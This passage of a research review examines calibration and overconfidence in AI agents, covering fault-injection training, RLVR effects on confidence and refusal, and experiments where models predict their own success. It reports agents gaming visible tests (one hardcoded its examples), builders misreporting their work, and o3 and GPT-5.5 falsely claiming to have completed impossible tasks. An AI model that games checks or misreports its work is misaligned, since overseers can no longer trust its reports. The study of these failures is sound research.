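Developers can also put such faults into training. *Learning to Act under Noise* does this for two Qwen3 models of different sizes. Each model makes 64 attempts at a task, and at most half of them involve a difficult customer or faulty tools. The algorithm compares each attempt only with others made under the same conditions. Otherwise, an attempt in which the model coped well with a broken tool might look worse than average, because attempts without faults succeed more often.

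Training starts with no faults. The program then compares the agent's success rates with and without each type of fault. When the gap for a type falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes that type more severe and more frequent. No fault makes a task unsolvable, because an impossible task would give a misleading reward.

The study removed parts of the method one at a time, using food-delivery tasks and the smaller model:

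| Training | Success without faults | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| No faults | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Faults in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Faults in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Faults in some attempts, rising difficulty | 22.25% | 21.50% |

Training had almost no benefit when every attempt contained faults. Similarly, a small navigation agent learned little in Habitat when it trained without sliding. Most of the improvement came from mixing attempts with and without faults. Gradually raising the difficulty added another 1.5 points on the test with faults.

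The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a similar curriculum for a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. The next table compares its results with those for Qwen3, averaged over both model sizes and six kinds of task.

| Agent and test | Training | Success without faults | Success with faults | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, average | Before | 24.0% | 18.2% | 24% |
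| | Without faults | 32.3% | 24.8% | 23% |
| | With faults | 33.8% | 29.0% | 14% |
| LongCat, VitaBench | Before | 10.0% | 6.3% | 37% |
| | Without faults | 28.6% | 13.3% | 53% |
| | With faults | 29.3% | 20.5% | 30% |
| LongCat, τ²-bench | Before | 78.8% | 58.8% | 25% |
| | Without faults | 87.1% | 62.2% | 29% |
| | With faults | 88.2% | 67.1% | 24% |

Training with faults helped in every case and didn't lower scores on the ordinary tests. It is less clear that training in a forgiving environment makes an agent more fragile. Faults reduced Qwen3's score by about the same share before and after fault-free training. With faults, it kept about four-fifths of its gain from that training, which is more than the paper's description of a substantial loss suggests. LongCat became more fragile, especially on VitaBench, where its score rose by 18.6 points without faults but only 7 with them.

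Teams that included researchers from the Chinese company Meituan produced both training methods and the benchmark with faults, and the training and the tests use the same kinds of fault. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice on those kinds of fault. Neither study measured the agents' confidence, so nobody knows whether the agents trained with faults also judged their chances of success more accurately.

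### Passing the visible examples

A coding agent's own tests can also be forgiving if they cover only a small part of the job. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requests, for tasks such as translating scientific documents or proving theorems. Each coding agent could use two examples to test and improve its work. The team then froze the finished agent and ran it on six unseen cases, which also covered parts of the request that the examples left out.

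Eleven of the 50 agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples at the end of development, but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. All 50 averaged 11.2 on those cases, so a high score on the examples didn't indicate a better agent. One builder had written its two examples into the code. More often, the delivered program didn't work. Of the recorded runs on unseen cases, 58% were invalid, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time.

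Part of this gap arises because the unseen cases test more of the request. Wang and colleagues avoided that problem in another set of tasks by drawing the visible and unseen cases from the same pool. Builders had to improve a working agent's score on an existing benchmark, and the evaluation kept the version with the best visible score. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones, as one would expect when picking the best of several noisy scores. In one extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had its agent look for keywords and follow fixed instructions for the types of task it had seen. The agent's visible score rose by 59.4 points, while its unseen score fell by 15.1.

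The examples still helped with building. In a separate experiment on two tasks, builders with two examples scored about 30 points higher on unseen cases than builders with none. Builders with four examples did no better than those with two.

Some builders also claimed work that their own records contradicted. They did so in 6 of 42 final reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 reports on improved agents. But Wang and colleagues did not ask builders how likely their agents were to pass the unseen cases. A builder that stopped at 90 points may have expected to do well on them, or may just have had nothing left to test against.

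### Confidence after searching or running code

Xuan and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for its confidence and found that this depended on which tool it used. They tested the model without tools, with a tool it hadn't been trained to use, and after reinforcement learning with that tool. The tool was a search engine for general-knowledge questions (NQ and HotpotQA) and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems (AIME and MATH-500).

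The comparison uses the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so that any change comes from the model's confidence and not from a different set of questions. The table gives this average, with accuracy on all questions in brackets.

| Questions | Tool | Without tool | With tool, before training | With tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 87.9% (15.5%) | 90.1% (34.3%) | 94.8% (43.1%) |
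| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% (18.7%) | 91.1% (22.4%) | 96.7% (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% (12.2%) | 91.5% (4.4%) | 86.8% (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% (15.7%) | 90.4% (5.8%) | 87.9% (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% (63.4%) | 91.3% (48.6%) | 89.0% (77.0%) |

With search, the model became more confident in its wrong answers, and training raised that confidence further. Running code had the opposite effect. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool returns when something goes wrong. Faulty code often produces an error message. A search engine is more forgiving because it nearly always returns something, so the agent rarely sees that it has failed. Even when the results are poor, the agent may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

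This explanation is plausible but untested. The search questions were about facts and the code questions about mathematics, so the difference could come from the subject matter. A more convincing experiment would vary only the feedback, for instance by having the search engine report when it found nothing relevant.

Higher confidence in wrong answers also doesn't mean the model became more overconfident overall, because search made it right more often. If the model without tools was as confident about all the NQ questions as about the ones in the table, its confidence was about 72 points too high. After training with search, its ECE on NQ was 0.528, so its confidence was at most 53 points too high. By the same calculation, overconfidence hardly changed on HotpotQA (67 points before and at most 70 after) and fell on AIME 2024 from about 85 points to at most 69.

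The team then changed the reward for the search agents so that it also depended on the stated confidence $q$. An earlier method subtracts a Brier penalty, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R=Y-(q-Y)^2$$

Its weakness is that a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a correct answer with 0% confidence. If an agent has probability $p$ of being right and states it accurately, its expected reward is only $p^2$. A question with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.04, which is very little incentive to work on it. The new reward, called the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), keeps correct and wrong answers apart:

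$$R_{\text{MSCR}}=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)&\text{if the answer is correct}\\-\beta_2\,q^2&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If both weights are 1, the expected reward for an accurate estimate is $p+p^2$, so it is 0.24 for the same hard question. An agent does best to state its true probability only if the weights are equal. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 50% chance of being correct would do best to state 67%.

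On NQ, the three rewards gave these results:

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| | Brier penalty | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 61.1% | 0.363 | 0.563 |
| | Brier penalty | 65.2% | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| | MSCR | 69.3% | 0.238 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 45.7% | 0.452 | 0.634 |
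| | Brier penalty | 28.5% | 0.115 | 0.918 |
| | MSCR | 45.5% | 0.272 | 0.724 |

The Brier penalty gave the lowest calibration errors, but it also cut accuracy sharply in two of the three models. MSCR kept accuracy about the same or improved it, and still reduced calibration error by a third or more. AUROC also rose, so the agents had become slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The remaining errors were large. With code, MSCR reduced the ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024 problems.

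The search agents had trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. To test whether their calibration would carry over to a less orderly setting, Xuan and colleagues gave them live web search and a new set of factual questions, SimpleQA-verified. The agents trained with MSCR were still better calibrated than those trained for correctness alone.

But the live web was the easier environment. With the old copy of Wikipedia, the correctness-trained 3B agent answered 34.8% of these questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.610. With live search it answered 76.2% correctly, so its confidence can't have been more than 24 points too high on average. Its estimates became more accurate largely because the task got easier. The test moved the agent from a strict environment to a forgiving one, so it gives little evidence of how accurate MSCR's estimates would be if success became less likely.

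## How correctness rewards and solvable training tasks change confidence and refusal

Several teams have measured models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends only on whether an automatic check passes. This tests whether training makes a model overestimate itself more directly than comparing finished models does. But the teams mostly measured how often models refused impossible problems, or how much probability models gave to their own words, and neither is quite the same as a model's estimate of its chance of success.

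### Problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models trained only on solvable problems still respond that they can't solve an impossible one. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some problems unanswerable in DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. It could also leave a problem unchanged if no alteration would look natural.

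In one of the original problems, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to an unstated limit on a blackboard and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. The altered version doesn't say that the list starts at 1, so the erased number could be 7, if the list runs from 1 to 69, but it could also be 37, if the list runs from 27 to 44. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model, trained partly on altered problems, worked out that there was no unique answer and replied that it didn't know.

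The team trained four models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and instructed them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The models earned a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

When every training problem was solvable, all four models became less likely to refuse unanswerable problems, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, though, no model refused more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions, averaged over three tests.

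Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is from training on solvable problems only, and the second is from training on the set that includes the altered problems. The last column shows average accuracy across five tests of solvable math problems.

| Model | Refused: word problems | Refused: altered competition problems | Refused: factual questions | Accuracy on solvable problems |
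|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

When altered problems made up 10% of the training data, the three larger models recovered the refusals they had lost and ended up refusing far more often than before any of this training. The smallest model hardly changed at 10%. It learned to refuse only when the share was 30%, and it then refused about 90% of unanswerable questions.

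Accuracy fell by only two to four points on average. The largest losses, of 7 to 10 points, were in the three Qwen models on a test of 40 competition problems. Accuracy fell further with higher proportions of altered problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 45% with 50% altered problems, compared with about 55% with none.

The reward explains why there is a cost. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $u$ that a problem has no answer, and a probability $p$ that it would solve the problem if there is one. Refusing has an expected reward of $u$ and answering has $(1-u)p$, so refusing is better whenever

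$$p<\frac{u}{1-u}$$

For a hard problem that the model would solve one time in ten, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once $u$ exceeds about 9%. The training therefore rewards some refusals of hard but solvable problems. A model that couldn't tell altered problems from the rest at all would do best to refuse everything once half the problems were altered. The models kept most of their accuracy even when half were altered, so they had learned to tell many of the problems apart.

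It is less clear that they learned this for factual questions. The factual test consisted of 1,032 unanswerable questions, such as where all the aliens are, and the five tests of solvable problems were all mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, even answerable ones, would score 100% on the factual test. The jump from 9% to 99% shows that refusal spread beyond mathematics, but not that the model could recognize which factual questions to refuse.

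The program also counted a response as a refusal only if it had "I don't know" in the required place, so a model that explained that information was missing could still be marked as failing to refuse. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format. In a manual check of 300 altered problems, about 13% were faulty. Some still had an answer, for instance, so training sometimes rewarded a refusal where an answer was possible.

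### Confidence after training for correct answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked how confidence changes during training, which refusals alone don't show. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, they trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They measured confidence mainly by the probability the model assigned to the words of its own response. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in every response, including the wrong ones.

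This measure can differ a lot from an estimated chance of success. A model that always makes the same mistake gives its wrong solution a probability near 1, whereas a model that switches between several correct solutions gives each of them a lower probability. Ma and colleagues also had the model state its confidence. These are the averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Measure of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
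|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of its own words | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The calibration error fell on both measures because accuracy rose by 11 points and confidence rose by less. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from about 90% to about 95%. Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, still fell.

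Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. Their evidence is what they call positive calibration error, which includes only the bins of responses in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence was measured by the probability of the model's own words, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when the model stated its confidence. By their formula, this error cannot exceed the ECE, but in their results it often does, so they probably averaged over only the responses in the overconfident bins. If so, the rise in the first result means that those responses became more overconfident, but the total amount of overconfidence could still have fallen.

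The loss of discrimination is clearer. After training, the AUROC for stated confidence was 0.532, barely better than chance, so a user could hardly use it to decide which answers to check.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and sorted questions into five difficulty groups by how often the model's attempts failed. The model started with high confidence on easy questions and soon stopped learning from them. On hard questions, it started with lower confidence, improved slowly and still made many errors. By the end, confidence was close to 1 for both correct and incorrect responses. This study, too, measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its own words and didn't ask it to estimate its success.

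### Why confidence rises

Ma and colleagues' explanation starts from what the training maximizes. For a problem $x$, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses:

$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y\mid x)$$

They argue that the model has to end up certain because the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But that is only one of the best policies. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that uses each half the time also gets the full reward. The argument establishes only that the reward does nothing to preserve variety. If training does make the model settle on one response, it will probably respond in the same confident way to similar problems, where a small change can make a right answer wrong.

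Something still has to push the model towards certainty, and Zhou and colleagues' study of question difficulty looks for it in GRPO's update rule. The rule raises the probability of every word in an above-average response and lowers it in a below-average one, up to a cap in both directions. A further term, the KL penalty, pulls probabilities back towards those of an older copy of the model, with a strength proportional to

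$$1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is a word's current probability and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability in the older copy. If training has made a word ten times likelier, this is 0.9, a weak pull downwards. If training has made it ten times less likely, this is −9, a pull upwards that is ten times as strong. The penalty therefore reverses decreases much more forcefully than increases.

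A model trained with GRPO also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including a success. So although adding very hard problems would make an environment less forgiving, it would probably do little to lower the model's confidence.

Another feature of GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict random yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded them with a logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with the PPO or RLOO algorithm were well calibrated.

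They traced the difference to a step in which GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group contains two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.118 more when the event happens and 0.693 less when it doesn't. On average the accurate 80% forecast scores higher, because $0.2\times0.693=0.139$ is more than $0.8\times0.118=0.094$. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between the two scores the same size whether or not the event happens. The 90% forecast then has the higher average because it scores higher four times in five, so training pushes the forecasts towards certainty.

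This may explain some of the increase in confidence that Ma and colleagues measured with GRPO, although they rewarded correct answers rather than forecasts. It can't explain the drop in refusals that Shi and colleagues found, because they used PPO.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI has used a remedy like the 10% of altered problems to train a commercial model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that an earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't. OpenAI thinks models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It therefore gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 some training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware the agent didn't have, or were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI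 switched off the tools, made them return errors, or removed something essential, such as the image a user was asking about.

OpenAI then measured how often the model's responses misrepresented its actions or its reasoning. The table also includes results for two later models from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The tests may have changed between the two documents, so the safest comparisons are between o3 and GPT-5 and between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

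| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | | |
| Missing image, strict answer format | | | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | | | 34.1% | 54% |
| Ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 did much better than o3 on tests that closely resembled its new training tasks. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3. The training may therefore have taught GPT-5 to admit particular kinds of obstacles more than to recognize impossible tasks in general.

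The improvement also didn't last on every test. When images were missing, GPT-5.2 invented answers far more often than GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of this to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, which left no room to say that the image was missing, but the rate also rose when the format was flexible. In some impossible coding tasks, the request didn't match the software project the agent had been given. GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing project from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably harmless because the agent at least tried to do the work.

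Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, later gave models its own impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

OpenAI compared whole models, which differ in many ways besides the impossible tasks, so it isn't certain that those tasks caused GPT-5's improvement. The tests also measure whether a model makes false reports, not whether it overestimates its ability. OpenAI counts answers that are more confident than the model's reasoning as a type of deception, and in those cases the reasoning contained doubt that the answer left out.

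### Easy tasks or the reward rule

None of this settles whether forgiving environments cause overconfidence or whether rewarding only correct answers would cause it anyway. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) takes the second view, stating that a correctness reward doesn't produce calibration and that developers have to train for it. If that is right, harder training tasks alone wouldn't fix overconfidence.

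The growth of confidence fits this view fairly well. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems, which are not easy for a model of that size, and its confidence still rose. The model was also badly overconfident before they began, but its developers had already trained it in other ways, and that training may have been forgiving.

For refusals, the reward and the choice of tasks work together:

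| Training problems | "I don't know" never earns a reward | "I don't know" earns 1 if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| All solvable | Refusing never pays | Refusing never pays |
| 10% unanswerable | Refusing never pays | Refusing pays on a tenth of problems |

Ordinary RLVR is in the top left. Shi and colleagues used the reward in the right-hand column throughout and changed only the problems. The larger models went from refusing almost none of the unanswerable questions to refusing most of them. This is good evidence that the choice of training tasks can change how a model behaves when it can't succeed. But if a developer added unanswerable problems to ordinary RLVR without changing the reward, refusing would still never be rewarded, and the model would probably keep answering.

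Nobody appears to have run the corresponding experiment on confidence, training some copies of a model in a forgiving environment and others in a strict one. Comparing one model's confidence on easy and hard tests can't replace that experiment, because the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues measured can make overconfidence grow with difficulty regardless of training. This pattern can persist even when training rewards calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained with RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward, were underconfident on the easier MATH-500 and overconfident on harder problems from the 2026 AIME.

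A team could set up this experiment fairly easily by sorting DeepScaleR by how often a model solves each problem, then training one copy on problems it solves about 80% of the time and another on problems it solves about 20% of the time. The variance of a reward of 0 or 1 is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 in both cases, so the copies would start with about equally strong feedback. Each copy would then estimate its chances of solving the same new problems, with no reward for the estimates. If the copy trained on easier problems overestimated its accuracy more than the other copy did, the difference would come from the training problems, since the reward rule was the same for both.

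## Experiments that ask agents to predict their own success

The most direct way to find out whether an agent overestimates itself is to ask it to estimate its chance of success and then let it try. Several teams have done this with already trained models in software work, household tasks, a video game and research mathematics. Most of the models overestimated how often they would succeed, though a few recent ones underestimated it. None of the experiments varied how the models were trained, so they can't show whether forgiving environments caused the errors.

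### Forecasts before any work

Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Before attempting a task, each model estimated its chance of solving it in one try. The prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model wrote the code in a separate conversation, and automatic tests checked it.

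Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most did better than chance at identifying which tasks they would solve. More capable models did not reliably make better predictions. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and the ability to identify solvable tasks seemed to improve too, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

The team turned off extended reasoning for these forecasts because a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a number, and the number would then not have been a forecast. The results therefore describe models that had less opportunity to reason than usual.

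### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In the team's next experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row. Each paid $1 for solving one BigCodeBench task, with a $1 penalty for failure. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

To build the offers, Barkan and colleagues found 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can mix solvable and unsolvable tasks in $2^9=512$ patterns, and the team used each pattern once. Exactly half of the tasks at every position were therefore solvable. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the team replaced the tasks on which they broke the pattern.) If a model accepts a fraction $a$ of the solvable tasks and $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

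$$\tfrac{1}{2}a-\tfrac{1}{2}b=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

Perfect judgement earns 50 cents per contract. Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. But their AUROC improved only slightly, so they had not become much better at telling which tasks they could do.

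A model can earn more by accepting fewer tasks, even if it gets no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of 5 cents per contract. If it raises its cut-off without changing how it ranks the tasks, it might accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of 20 cents.

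Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even though the prompt told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The limited feedback may partly explain this. A model never learned whether it could have solved a task it declined, so a selective model saw itself succeed on more than half of the contracts it accepted. Even at the last offer, a model had at most eight results to learn from.

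### Whether the decisions made sense

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' decisions were rational given their own estimates. For each level of profit so far, $w$, they looked for the estimate $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions. A rational agent should be indifferent at its cut-off, so the value $u$ that it places on money must satisfy

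$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\big(1-p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

Utility is scaled so that $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. If a model with no profit yet accepts only when its chance of success is above 70%, then $0.7+0.3\,u(-1)=0$ and $u(-1)$ is about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much to the model as gaining one.

Every model was risk-averse in this sense. That partly made up for overconfidence, because a model that says 65% when its true chance is 50% does no harm if it declines everything below 70%. But the prompt set the goal of maximizing profit, which calls for a cut-off of 50%. It also instructed the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so their caution may come as much from that instruction as from any lasting attitude to risk.

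The evidence for rationality is weaker than the high match rate suggests. A model that accepts 95% of its offers will match a cut-off of zero 95% of the time, whatever its estimates are. Models also had to give their estimate directly before their decision, which makes it easy for the two to agree. The stakes never changed, whereas Moon varied the threshold and found that small open models hardly responded to it. The two results are compatible, since a model can keep to a cut-off without adjusting it to the penalty for failure.

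### Forecasts after every tool call

To test longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software projects. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, a limit that rarely constrained them. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the fault, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its fix. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they were testing the accuracy of these estimates, not whether the models succeeded.

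All ten models were overconfident, and most did not estimate better as they learned more about each problem, although the team had expected them to. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident during the work, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident.

The Sonnet models' discrimination, or ability to tell success from failure, rose and then fell below where it started. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on the others, so the gap widened at first and then shrank. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the loss when they reflected on the fix they had submitted. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination at the end than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the rest, so the lack of reasoning in the earlier tests probably doesn't explain the overconfidence in those tests.

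### Asking a second agent

Kaddour and colleagues had one agent attempt each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and separate agents, built on the same model, estimate its chance of success. The estimating agents could read files and search the project but not run code. One saw only the task. Others saw the working agent's record at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and another reviewed the finished patch. A further reviewer was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

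| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patches that passed** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate at 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Same, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Only one of these 18 averages, Claude's 17%, is below the actual success rate. SWE-bench Pro's tests wrongly reject some correct patches, so the real gaps are smaller than the table shows. But the tests would have to wrongly reject a great many patches for Gemini's 99% to be accurate.

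The agents' estimates of their success fell as they worked, but the drop was almost useless for predicting failure. Average confidence in the attempts that would succeed stayed within 5 points of that in the attempts that would fail. Claude's estimates dropped slightly more in the successful attempts (by 46 points) than in the failed ones (by 38).

Reading a finished patch didn't clearly help either. These are the AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them:

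| Model | Before the work | Finished patch | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models predicted their success slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a program needed to support a new dark-mode setting in its browser engine. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix required the exact name of an internal setting that it couldn't look up. The agent that reviewed the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

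With 100 tasks, though, the intervals overlap so much that the whole pattern could be due to chance. Only one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.5. Faulty tests would also tend to push AUROC towards 0.5 by mislabelling outcomes. The overconfidence is much better established. All nine Brier scores for these three kinds of estimate were worse than the 0.25 that an agent would get by saying 50% every time.

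Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence, because Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own. On 25 tasks, Gemini gave GPT's patches an average 91% chance of passing and its own 72%, while GPT gave its own 74% and Gemini's 51%. Both models were partly justified in rating GPT's patches higher, because those patches passed more often.

### Looking for bugs, or just correcting the numbers

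Asking reviewers to look for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three models. For example, a one-line patch to Open Library, an online book catalogue, was meant to make a missing identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw that the new line matched its neighbours and put the patch's chance of success at 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would drop the identifier anyway, and put the chance at 25%. The patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an ordinary reviewer mainly collects reasons why a patch is right, and that the instruction to look for bugs makes it collect reasons why the patch might be wrong.

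When nearly all estimates are too high, anything that lowers them will improve calibration, even if the reviewer has found nothing wrong. To check whether this explained the improvement, the team compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed. The instruction therefore lowered both groups' estimates by about the same amount and added no information about which patches were bad.

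Simple arithmetic can do that more cheaply. Platt scaling replaces each estimate $s$ with

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit known outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. The reason is not flattering to the original estimates. If $s$ says little about the outcome, the best $a$ is close to zero, and every patch gets a number near the overall success rate of 35%, much as the base-rate agent gave every task 40%. As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling also leaves the AUROC unchanged.

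Fitting $a$ and $b$ also requires outcomes from tasks like those the agent will face. If a developer fitted them to results from a forgiving environment, the corrected estimates would reflect that environment's success rate. Bug-finding needs no outcomes, but it cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

For the other two models, bug-finding may have helped distinguish failed patches from successful ones, which rescaling can't do. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses bug-finding to improve the patches themselves. After a coding agent submits a patch, it is prompted up to three times to assume that the patch is wrong and attack it as a hostile reviewer would.

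### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies of software agents disagree about what happens to confidence during the work. The Sonnet models' estimates rose, while those for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% to 17%. The experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | The working agent | A separate agent reading its record |
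| What the prompt asks | The chance of fixing the fault with the remaining tool calls | The chance of success, after checking the approach and looking for signs of confusion |
| When | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the attempt |
| Claude models | Mostly Sonnet models | Opus 4.5 |
| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |

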